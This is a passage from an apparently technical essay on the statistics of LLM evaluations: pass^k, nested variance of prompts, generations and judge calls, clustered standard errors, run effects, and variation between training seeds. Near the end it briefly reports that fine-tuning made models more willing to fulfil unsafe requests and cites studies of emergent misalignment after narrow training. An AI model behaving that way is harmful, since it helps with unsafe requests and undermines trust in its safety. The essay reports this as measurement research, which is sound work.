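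System B's owner can leave task 1 to the system and give task 2 to a person. System A's owner can't rely on it for either task, but A is the better choice if retries take little time or money and someone can recognise a success. The mean is no help in choosing between them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same point about agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task and found low consistency in all of them. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable if it acts alone.

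Milletarì and Kundu stress that evaluators have to compute pass^k for each task before averaging. Raising the overall mean to the power k gives 12.5% for both systems above, which is wrong for B. This shortcut underestimates pass^k whenever some tasks are easier than others, and the error can be large. In Yao and colleagues' simulated shop, GPT-4o completed about 61% of tasks in 2024, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only 2%. So GPT-4o must have been highly dependable on some tasks and much less so on others.

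Estimating pass^k from a few attempts takes some care too. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, Yao and colleagues' unbiased estimate is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. With 4 successes in 5 attempts and k = 3, that is 4/10, or 40%. Cubing the observed 80% gives 51%, which is too high on average because it counts some attempts more than once.

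More recent evaluations report both measures. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that pass^3 scores were one-half to one-third of pass@3 scores. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical work, GPT-6 Astra had equal pass^3 and pass@3 on one group of tasks. That can only happen if, on each task, the model succeeded all three times or failed all three times.

When an LLM judge decides whether each answer succeeds, its inconsistency lowers pass^k. Suppose the assistant answers a question perfectly every time, but the judge passes a perfect answer only 95% of the time. Then pass^8 is 0.95^8, or about 66%, and a reader would blame the assistant for the judge's inconsistency. τ-bench avoids this by checking the final state of a database instead of using an LLM judge.

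### If the evaluator reports only an average

When an evaluator compares two systems over hundreds of prompts and publishes only the average, verdicts that flip between runs mostly don't matter, as long as the gap between the systems is much larger than the change in the average between runs. The flips mostly cancel, so a second run gives nearly the same average. Yorke agrees that a judge can be reliable enough to rank two models without being reliable enough to label single prompts. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found the same pattern with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. About 5% of verdicts flipped between reruns, but no system's overall win or loss against the baseline changed.

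The objection gets weaker as the average covers fewer items. Evaluators often break results down by topic, and a topic may have only 20 prompts. If 20% of verdicts flipped between win and loss from one run to the next, the change in that topic's win rate between runs would have a standard deviation of 10 points, even if the overall win rate hardly moved.

It also fails when someone turns the average into a decision. If GPT-4.1 mini had needed a score of at least 53, it would have failed on Yorke's first run and passed on the other two. Rankings can be just as sensitive. Yorke ranked each run against Arena-Hard's published results for 27 other models, using the benchmark's own scoring. GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th, because several models scored within about two points of it.

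## Whether the standard error covers prompts, generations or judge calls

Yorke's three runs used the same prompts and the same answers, so only the judge calls could change the score. Someone else might repeat the evaluation by having both models answer the prompts again, or by picking 500 new prompts, and the score would then probably change more. These are all ways of repeating the evaluation, but they change the score by different amounts, and a single standard error can describe only one of them.

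### Three repeats of one evaluation

In the equation from the first section, each score is a long-run average μ plus a term for the prompt, a term for the generation and a term for the judge call. (The run effect r can wait until the next section.) Averaging all NKM scores gives

$$\bar{y} = \mu + \bar{a} + \bar{b} + \bar{c}$$

where $\bar{a}$ averages N prompt terms, $\bar{b}$ averages NK generation terms and $\bar{c}$ averages NKM judge-call terms. The variance of an average of independent terms is the variance of one term divided by their number, and the variances of independent quantities add, so

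$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{NK} + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{NKM}$$

Here $\sigma_p^2$ is the prompt variance, $\sigma_g^2$ the generation variance and $\sigma_j^2$ the judge-call variance. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this formula for a panel of judges, with an extra term that accounts for which judges the evaluator happened to pick.

More judge calls reduce only the judge-call term, more generations reduce both the generation and judge-call terms, and only more prompts reduce all three.

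When a repeat keeps a source of variation fixed, the term for that source drops out, because it is the same in both runs. Suppose the support assistant's judge scores from 0 to 100, and the standard deviations are 15 for prompts, 25 for generations and 6 for judge calls (variances of 225, 625 and 36). The evaluator uses 50 prompts, 20 generations per prompt and 5 judge calls per generation, for 5,000 scores. In the table, "spread" means the standard deviation of the average over many repeats of the kind described.

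| What the repeat draws again | Variance of the average | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Judge calls | 36/5,000 = 0.0072 | 0.08 |
| Generations and judge calls | 625/1,000 + 0.0072 = 0.632 | 0.80 |
| Prompts, generations and judge calls | 225/50 + 0.632 = 5.132 | 2.27 |

An evaluator who treats all 5,000 scores as independent gets a standard error of 0.42. The variance of a single score is 225 + 625 + 36 = 886, so the standard deviation is 29.8, which is then divided by √5,000. The result is five times the spread for re-judging, about half the spread for regenerating, and less than a fifth of the spread for new prompts.

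A standard error of 0.42 gives a 95% confidence interval of ± 0.83 points. If a second evaluator repeats the whole evaluation with new prompts, the new average will fall inside that interval about 20% of the time. If the scores were independent, it would be 83%. If the second evaluator keeps the prompts and regenerates the answers, it is about 54%.

Extra judge calls mostly make the pooled standard error more misleading. With 50 calls per generation instead of 5, the evaluator would collect 45,000 more scores and the pooled standard error would fall to 0.13, but the spread for regenerating would stay at 0.79 and the spread for new prompts at 2.26.

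### When pooling gives too large a number

Pooling doesn't always understate. If the judge scores each generation once (M = 1), there are 1,000 scores and the pooled standard error is 29.8/√1,000 = 0.94. The spread for regenerating is

$$\sqrt{\frac{625 + 36}{1000}} = 0.81$$

so the pooled figure is now too large for someone who reuses the prompts. It is still far too small for someone who doesn't, because the spread for new prompts is 2.27 as before.

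Writing both variances over the same denominator shows when the direction changes:

$$\text{pooled: } \frac{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_g^2 + \sigma_j^2}{NKM} \qquad \text{regenerating: } \frac{M\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_j^2}{NKM}$$

Pooling understates the spread for regenerating when

$$\sigma_p^2 < (M-1)\,\sigma_g^2$$

Pooling makes two mistakes with opposite effects. It includes the differences between prompts, which stay the same when the evaluation is repeated on the same prompts, and this makes the standard error too large. It also treats five judge calls on one answer as five answers, which makes the standard error too small. With one judge call per answer (M = 1), the second mistake doesn't occur, so pooling can't understate the spread. With M = 2, the example already meets the condition for understating it, since 225 is less than 625, and the pooled standard error is 0.67 against a true spread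 of 0.80.

For the other two repeats, the direction of the error from pooling is fixed. If prompts differ in difficulty, pooling always overstates the spread for re-judging, and it understates the spread for new prompts unless K and M are both 1.

### Pseudoreplication

Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, defines pseudoreplication as treating observations as statistically independent when they are not. This can happen when researchers measure the same subject several times or when samples are nested. He checked the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found pseudoreplication in 12% of them. He suspected it in another 36%, which gave too little information to tell.

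*What is the optimum design for my animal experiment?* gives the example of measuring blood pressure in rodents, where researchers take several readings a day from each animal because single readings are erratic. The extra readings measure that animal's blood pressure more accurately, but they don't increase the number of animals. The article also cites a survey of studies that treated one level (such as parents) and measured another (such as their offspring). Half of them had pseudoreplication, and only 22% had genuine replication.

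A prompt is like an animal in a study, and its generations and judge calls are like repeated readings from that animal. LLM evaluations can repeat readings far more often than animal studies do, because another judge call is so cheap. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which concerns models that misbehave broadly after narrow training, avoids treating these repeats as independent by grouping each prompt with its paraphrases and all of their generations. For one measurement, 195 prompt identifiers turned out to be 75 distinct prompts. The paper estimates that counting every row as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than 100-fold.

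That factor is probably an upper limit, because generations from one prompt are rarely so alike that they count as a single observation. In the worked example, 5,000 scores from 50 prompts estimate the average for new prompts as precisely as 173 independent scores would (886/5.132).

### Clustered standard errors

Miller borrows a correction from the social sciences for questions that come in groups, such as several reading-comprehension questions about one passage. Each group is a cluster. If n is the total number of scores, and d and d′ are the deviations of two scores from the overall mean, the clustered standard error is

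$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d\,d'}$$

where the sum runs over every pair of scores in the same cluster. When a hard passage drags two scores below the mean, the product of their deviations is positive and the standard error grows. If scores in a cluster are unrelated, positive and negative products roughly cancel, which leaves the ordinary standard error.

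The four scores in the first section were 6, 8, 7 and 9, with a standard error of 0.65. Suppose now that the 6 and 7 came from one prompt and the 8 and 9 from another. The deviations are −1.5 and −0.5 for one prompt and 0.5 and 1.5 for the other, so each pair has a product of 0.75. The two products sum to 1.5, and multiplying by 2/4² gives 0.19. Adding the squared ordinary standard error of 0.42 gives 0.60, whose square root is 0.78. (Two clusters are far too few for a dependable estimate, but the arithmetic is the same with 200.)

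The effect of clustering varies a lot between benchmarks. Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models in 2024. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44. On MGSM, which translates each maths problem into several languages, they were 1.62 and 0.86. On RACE-H, another reading test, they were 0.51 and 0.46, so ignoring the clusters would have understated the error only slightly.

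In a judged evaluation, the natural cluster is a prompt with all of its KM scores. If every prompt has equally many scores, the clustered formula gives practically the same result as Miller's simpler remedy from the first section, the ordinary formula applied to prompt averages. In the worked example, the variance of the 50 prompt averages is about

$$225 + \frac{625}{20} + \frac{36}{100} = 256.6$$

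The standard deviation is therefore 16.0, and dividing by √50 gives 2.27, the spread for new prompts. The evaluator can get this figure without estimating the three variances separately.

Each cluster has to include all the scores that depend on one another. If the 50 prompts were ten customer complaints, each worded five ways, each complaint would be a cluster, and there would be 10 clusters instead of 50. The clustered standard error always estimates the spread for new prompts, so it is too large for anyone who plans to reuse the old ones.

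### Answering each question several times

Miller also works out what an evaluator gains by having the model answer each question K times. He writes $x_i$ for the model's expected score on question $i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ for the variance of its scores around that expectation. With n questions, the variance of the mean is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{E[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

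This is the nested formula with generations and judge calls merged into one term.

In his example, answers are either right or wrong, and the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average of $\sigma_i^2$ is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the total variance by a third, four by half, and six by five-ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Once $E[\sigma_i^2]/K$ is much smaller than Var(x), more answers per question barely reduce the total variance.

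The worked example is already past that point. Doubling K from 20 to 40 would reduce the spread for regenerating from 0.80 to 0.56, but the spread for new prompts would only fall from 2.27 to 2.19.

Evaluators who generate only one answer per prompt can compute a correct standard error for new prompts, but they can't tell whether a low score came from a hard prompt or an unlucky generation. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) uses the term "sampling fallacy" for treating one generation as representative of everything a model might write in response to a prompt. The paper focuses on studies that compare prompt wordings, where random variation between generations can look like an effect of the wording.

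### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives names to the two parts. Prediction noise comes from generating different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from having sampled these questions instead of others. The total follows from the law of total variance. If A is the model's score, x the question and ε the randomness in answering it, then

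$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[E_\varepsilon[A]\big] + E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big]$$

with data variance as the first term on the right and prediction variance as the second.

Wang points out that repeated runs on fixed questions can only show prediction noise. Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, model B gets 52 right, and both always give the same answers, so repeating the test won't change either score. Across new sets of 100 questions, however, A's score will vary with a standard deviation of 5, so B's lead of 2 means very little. Similarly, when developers repeatedly test a model on the same questions during training, a smooth curve shows that prediction noise is small but doesn't measure data noise.

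What NIST calls "benchmark accuracy" concerns only a fixed set of questions, so data noise doesn't matter and the right spread to use is the one from regenerating the answers. Wang's example is a driving theory test whose questions are public. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) describes NIST's method, which uses a statistical model to split the variance and estimate how hard each question is.

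Although data noise never shows up in repeats, an evaluator can estimate it from one set of questions with at least two answers each. Let $\bar{y}_i$ be the average of the K scores on question $i$, and $s_i^2$ their variance (dividing by K − 1). Wang's estimators amount to

$$\text{prediction variance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i^2$$

$$\text{data variance} = \mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}_i) - \frac{\text{prediction variance}}{K}$$

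The subtraction is necessary because question averages differ partly by luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on every question and answers each one five times. The questions are equally hard, so the data variance is 0, but the averages still have a variance of 0.25/5 = 0.05. Adding questions doesn't remove this error, because every question's average contains it. Wang tested the estimators of the data variance of the difference between two models on the maths benchmark MATH500, with five answers per question. Without the subtraction, the error was still about 70% with 2,000 resampled questions.

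Wang's data come from tests with known answers, so they involve no judge. In a judged evaluation with M = 1, the prediction variance also includes the judge's variation, and the worked example would give 625 + 36 = 661. To separate the judge's variation from the variation between generations, an evaluator has to judge at least some generations twice. The variance between judge calls on the same generation estimates $\sigma_j^2$, and subtracting $\sigma_j^2/M$ from the variance of the generation averages within a prompt leaves $\sigma_g^2$.

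Subtraction can also produce a negative variance estimate. Zhu and colleagues follow the usual convention of setting such estimates to zero, as they did for the generation variance of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one of their benchmarks. They explain that the variance in these cases was negligible compared with the remaining noise, but not necessarily zero.

### How large the three variances are in practice

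The judge-call standard deviation of 6 in the worked example is realistic. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses, a judge scored the same outputs ten times. The standard deviation of each output's ten scores averaged between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on the metric, which is 4 to 5 points on a 0–100 scale.

Judge calls usually contribute little to the variance of a mean, because their variance is divided by the total number of calls, which is the largest divisor. In Messing's analysis of 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate, variation between repeated calls was large for single items but made up less than 0.5% of the variance of the mean.

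Whether prompts or generations contribute more variance is harder to guess. Zhu and colleagues measured both for five models in 2026. On MT-Bench, which has 80 varied questions, prompt variance was larger for every model. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 1.53, against a generation variance of 0.27. On MindEval, which has 50 simulated therapy sessions, generation variance was larger for four of the five models. For Qwen, it was 0.100, against a prompt variance of 0.034. Zhu and colleagues explain that every MindEval session tests the same things with a different patient, so the sessions hardly differ in difficulty. An evaluator therefore can't apply one benchmark's proportions to another.

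### Ten runs of a coding benchmark

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) repeated whole evaluations and measured how much the average scores varied. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which automated tests, not a judge, decide whether the agent succeeded. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds (programs that give a model its tools and feed the results back to it) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total.

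The model DeepSWE-preview with the scaffold nano-agent, at temperature 1.0, solved 31.4% of tasks on average. Its ten scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The usual formula for right-or-wrong results gives a single run a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.314 \times 0.686}{500}} = 0.021$$

or 2.1 points, which is twice as large as the spread they observed.

The formula isn't wrong, but it answers a question about new tasks, and these runs reused the old ones. If the agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of these probabilities, then

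$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

The left side is 0.215, so the standard error is √(0.215/500), or about 2.1 percentage points. When the same tasks are run again, only the variation measured by the first term on the right can change the score. A standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs implies that this term is about 500 × 0.01² = 0.05. The remaining 0.165, roughly three-quarters of the total, comes from some tasks being harder than others. In the extreme case, an agent that solved the same 157 tasks every time would score 31.4% in every run, and the formula would still give a standard error of 2.1 points.

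Ten runs determine a standard deviation only roughly. The usual 95% interval for it runs from 0.7 to 1.8 points, which is still below 2.1. (That interval assumes normally distributed scores, and this was the only one of the twelve configurations to fail Bjarnason and colleagues' test for that.) The other configurations show the same pattern. Here are the six that used each model's recommended temperature, with the standard error calculated from the mean:

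| Model | Scaffold | Mean | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 | 2.1 |

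Bjarnason and colleagues report that the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a gain of 2 or 3 points between single runs may be luck. They are right, but this is only an argument against reporting a score without an error bar. A standard error of 2.1 gives a 95% interval of ± 4.1 points, which is more than wide enough to account for that variation when the same tasks are rerun.

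### Re-judging as the only check

Evaluators who repeat part of an evaluation tend to repeat the easiest part. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice harmful intent that emerges over a conversation about an image. GPT-5-mini scores the answers from 1 to 5 for safety awareness and for helpfulness. To check that randomness was not driving the results, Liu and colleagues had the judge score the same outputs from five models three times. The standard deviations of the average scores ranged from 0.0026 to 0.066. They conclude that the evaluation is stable and that the trends are "not sensitive to repeated scoring".

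The conclusion is correct as worded, but re-judging was their only check on stability, and it has the smallest of the three spreads. They also compared the judge with human raters on 50 outputs, but that tests agreement, not stability. They did not regenerate any answers, so these figures don't show how much a model's score would change if it had the same conversations again.

Regenerating the answers probably wouldn't move a model's safety score far. The benchmark has 752 scenarios, each with a harmful conversation of either type, with and without the image, so each safety score should average about 1,500 answers. If regenerating changed a typical answer's score by a standard deviation of one point, the average would vary by about 0.026, while many of the gaps between models are several tenths of a point.

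The largest of their figures was for LLaVA 1.6 7B, whose safety average had a standard deviation of 0.066 over the three passes, although the answers never changed. The figure for Llama 3.2 90B was 0.0035. If the passes covered the full set, independent judge calls can hardly explain the LLaVA figure. By the same arithmetic, even a judge whose score for each answer varied by a full point would move the average by only 0.026. Something seems to have shifted many of LLaVA's scores in the same direction.

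## Disturbances that shift every score in a run

A disturbance that moves many scores together, as apparently happened with LLaVA's, is a run effect, the term r in the first section's equation.

### A floor under the spread

Suppose a run produces n scores that have nothing in common except the run effect, such as one score on each of n unrelated prompts. Writing $e_i$ for whatever is specific to score $i$, the average is

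$$\bar{y} = \mu + r + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

The average of n copies of r is still r, so only the last term shrinks as n grows. With $\sigma_r^2$ for the run variance and $\sigma_w^2$ for the variance of scores within a run,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \sigma_r^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}$$

The standard error estimates only the second part. An evaluator calculates it from the distances between the scores and their own average, and r cancels because the average contains it too:

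$$y_i - \bar{y} = e_i - \bar{e}$$

The averages of repeated runs will therefore have a standard deviation of at least $\sigma_r$, the run standard deviation, however many scores each run has.

The table uses a run standard deviation of 2 points and a within-run standard deviation of 30, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the chance that a second run's mean falls inside the first run's 95% confidence interval.

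| Scores per run | Standard error | Real spread of the mean | Second mean inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 2.2 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 2.0 | 5% |

Without a run effect, the last column would be 83% in every row. With one, a larger sample makes the interval less likely to contain the next result, because the interval keeps shrinking while the spread between runs levels off. A run effect of this size hardly matters at 100 scores, but at 100,000 it accounts for nearly all of the variation between runs.

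Splitting the same number of scores over several runs makes the overall mean vary less. With ten runs of 1,000 scores, its variance is 4/10 + 900/10,000 = 0.49, or a spread of 0.7 points, compared with 2.0 for one run of 10,000. This assumes that each run has a new disturbance, but ten runs in one afternoon may well share the same one.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Survey statisticians describe the same problem with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is the correlation between two scores from the same group. When the groups are runs,

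$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_w^2} = \frac{4}{4 + 900} = 0.0044$$

The design effect is the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of a mean, compared with the same number of independent scores:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

The design effect is 5.4 for 1,000 scores from one run and about 443 for 100,000. Dividing the number of scores by the design effect gives the number of independent scores that would be equally informative, which is 184 for 1,000 scores and 225 for 100,000. This equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 226.

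A correlation of 0.0044 sounds negligible, but the formula multiplies it by the size of the group. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, worked with the opposite combination. They gave 99 programming problems to 16 models five times each, and treated the five attempts at a problem as the group. The median correlation was 0.744, because models tend to pass a problem every time or fail it every time. With only five attempts per group, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.744 = 3.98, which is smaller than the 5.4 that a correlation of 0.0044 produces among 1,000 scores. (The formula predicts that correct intervals should be 1.99 times as wide as pooled ones, and Zhou and colleagues measured 2.05.)

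Their analysis assumes that attempts at the same problem are independent once the problem's difficulty is known. They note that caching or drift in the provider's service would break this assumption, and that they did not check for either.

Treating the scores from one run as independent repeats is pseudoreplication, just as it is for scores from one prompt. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering students, recommends, as a safe default, reducing each independent run to one number and calculating statistics across those numbers. For psychology experiments on language models, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) likewise treats each independently started session as the experimental unit.

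### Causes outside the prompts and answers

A disturbance can set a floor only if it is common to many scores. Suppose a service sends each judge call to one of ten hosting companies at random, and the companies' versions of the judge differ slightly. The differences then add to the judge-call variance and average out with the rest of it. But if most of Monday's calls go to one company and most of Tuesday's go to another, the differences shift the whole run.

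Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, found a hint of this. Three open-weight models, which anyone may host, judged the same 200 proofs four times each through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosting companies. Grayzel measured how often each judge's pass or fail matched a human's. The standard deviation of this agreement rate over the four runs was 1.1 points for Gemma-4-31B, with about 93% of its answers served by a single company, and 2.4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which ten companies served.

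The four DeepSeek results were 86.0%, 86.1%, 89.8% and 90.5%. The jump between the second and third runs could reflect a change in the mix of companies, or it could be chance. Even if both judges were equally variable, their standard deviations over four runs would differ by this much nearly a quarter of the time. Grayzel calls the pattern only suggestive, because there were just three judges and no run used a single fixed company.

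*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists context windows, safety wrappers and quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory) among the things that vary between hosts of the same open-weight model, and concludes that the model's name isn't enough to identify the service. The gap that Blackwell and colleagues found between Azure and OpenAI suggests that this can apply to closed models too. However, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found no reliable differences between accounts with the same provider. Its evaluators put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and two Claude models from three accounts each, at matched times.

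The time of day may also matter. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a dated version of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics question ten times every three hours, from August to October 2025. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.26. They attribute about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly rhythms, which together moved the expected score by up to 0.139 from peak to trough. The mean of 1,000 answers collected at one time of day would have a standard error of 0.008 but, if that is right, could be about 0.07 away from the long-run average.

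The evidence for the rhythms is weaker than a reader might infer from the 20% figure. Tschisgale and Wulff tested 88 frequencies separately at the 5% level and found six peaks, when about four would be expected by chance alone. They used one question and one model, and they present their explanation, that providers economise when their servers are busy, as a conjecture. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a data-analysis task over five days, including a weekend. Responses came faster at the weekend, but average performance stayed fairly stable.

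The AI company Scale reports larger swings, of as much as 10–15% from one day to the next, in metrics from its own judged tests of a chatbot for students. This is weak evidence for a run effect because the figure is a maximum and comes from a post promoting the company's remedy. Ordinary sampling can also produce such swings in a small test. If each run has 100 independent answers, each with a 50% chance of passing, the difference between two runs' pass rates has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

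Agents add more shared conditions because they run programs and call tools. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (February 2026) reports a gap of 6 percentage points on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. A resource limit is part of the set-up if the evaluator fixes and records it. When the available memory or processing time depends on what else the machines are doing that day, that variation is a run effect. Terminal-Bench has since recalibrated its limits by Anthropic's method, and version 4.0 gives agents eight hours for every task. Its maintainers now treat any change to the agent's environment as a reason to rerun old results.

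*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) adds outside services, rate limits and the versions of tool servers to the list. If the support assistant looks up orders through a service that is down for part of an evening, the outage will hurt every conversation that needs an order number during that time. In benchmarks such as τ-bench, a language model simulates the customer, so an update that made this model vaguer would make every task harder at once. Buchanan, Linderman and Re note in *Benchmarks as Software* that agents' environments drift after a benchmark's release as the outside software changes.

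Run effects can also be small. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports five runs of one GLM-5.1 configuration on machines the evaluators controlled. The overall index averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94, although 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. With only five runs, the true standard deviation could be as high as 2.7, but the total spread, including any run effect, was probably modest.

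### Twenty-three runs of LiveMCPBench

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of repeats for a judged benchmark of this kind in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. In a July 2026 audit, they ran the complete LiveMCPBench evaluation 23 times with the same agent, MiniMax-M2.7, and the default judge, GPT-4.1 mini. LiveMCPBench gives the agent 95 tasks to carry out with real software tools, and the judge decides whether each one succeeded. Across runs, the success rate ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

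The scoring procedure is unusual in that its criteria can change between runs. For each task, one call to a language model lists the key points a successful attempt should cover, and a second call judges the attempt against that list. Both calls are repeated in every run, so identical work could pass under one run's criteria and fail under the next. Vaghasiya and colleagues state that their spread combines changes in the criteria with changes in the judge's verdicts and in what the agent did.

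In LiveMCPBench, rewriting the criteria for each task does not by itself create a run effect, because a strict list for one task does not affect the scores on the other 94. A run effect would arise if the evaluator generated one rubric at the start of each run and applied it to every task. Scores that varied between runs by more than 95 separate successes and failures could explain would be evidence of a run effect.

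If task outcomes within a run are independent, the standard deviation of the success rate can be at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.694 \times 0.306}{95}} = 0.047$$

or 4.7 points. The observed 5.4 is higher, but 23 runs don't determine a standard deviation very precisely. Its 95% interval runs from about 4.2 to 7.6, which includes 4.7, and a true value of 4.7 would produce 5.4 or more about 15% of the time. The range of 18.9 points is not remarkable either. With a standard deviation of 4.7, the best and worst of 23 runs would differ by about 18 points on average.

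The evidence for a run effect is somewhat stronger than this comparison implies. Independent outcomes would produce a standard deviation of 4.7 points only if every task had the same 69.4% chance of success, and some tasks are surely harder than others. In Bjarnason and colleagues' coding runs, differences in difficulty made up about three-quarters of the total variance. If the share is the same here, independent outcomes would produce a standard deviation of only 2.4 points, far below the interval. The run effect would then have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, compared with 2.6 if all tasks were equally hard. The audit therefore supports a run effect but doesn't prove one. Counting how many of the 23 runs passed each task would largely settle the question.

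The audit's practical conclusion holds either way. Vaghasiya and colleagues argue that one run can't separate models whose scores are a few points apart. An evaluator with a single run should have reached the same conclusion from its standard error of about 4.7 points. The risk would be greater for a version with 9,500 tasks, where the standard error would be below half a point but a run effect of 2.6 points would remain.

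### Training runs as the unit of replication

Many evaluations test a training method. A researcher fine-tunes a model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, and asks whether the method made it safer or more capable. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. A different seed gives a slightly different model, and every score from that model shares the difference. The training run then takes the role of r.

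Whether variation between training seeds matters depends on the claim. A company that wants to know how well its finished assistant performs can ignore other seeds, because it will deploy only this model. But if the company retrains the assistant every month, or if researchers claim that a method improves models, each training run counts as one observation, no matter how many answers the evaluator collects from it.

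Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to reason in Greek. They had spent several weeks interpreting differences in accuracy between training recipes before they trained one Qwen configuration three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The test questions were the same and the models always chose the most probable token, so neither prompts nor token sampling explains the gap. The questions had known answers, so there was no judge. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had estimated the uncertainty from the choice of 1,000 test questions at ±3.4 points.

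Kirouane and Petrocheilos write that the result "invalidated five conclusions we had already written down". The standard deviation over the three seeds is 4.4 points, but three runs are too few to estimate it well, and its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. The usual 95% interval for the recipe's mean accuracy is 73.8 ± 10.9. They calculate that reliably detecting an effect of 6.3 points would have taken about 11 seeds per recipe, which was beyond their budget.

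The seed didn't affect every measure. All three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. So a training method can have a repeatable effect on one measure even when its effect on another is uncertain.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of harmless instructions, with five seeds for each combination. A judge then decided how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, Llama's safety score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. A single score in that range has a standard error of about 2 points, and five draws with that standard error would typically span less than 5 points, but these spanned 9. Since this was the most extreme of many cases, the usual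 effect of the seed must have been smaller. The main finding, that fine-tuning made the models more willing to help with unsafe requests, held for every seed.

Some safety findings do not hold consistently across fine-tuning seeds. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open-source models for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training, and found it consistently across seeds in only two. For the other ten, collecting more answers from a single fine-tuned copy would have given a precise rate for that copy but little information about copies trained with other seeds.

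The size of the seed effect varies too much for a rule of thumb. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports standard deviations of roughly 0.3 to 0.8 points over three runs for a baseline method on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents direct the training of Qwen3-4B-Base, most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, but one reached 6.9.

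### Repeats that are copies

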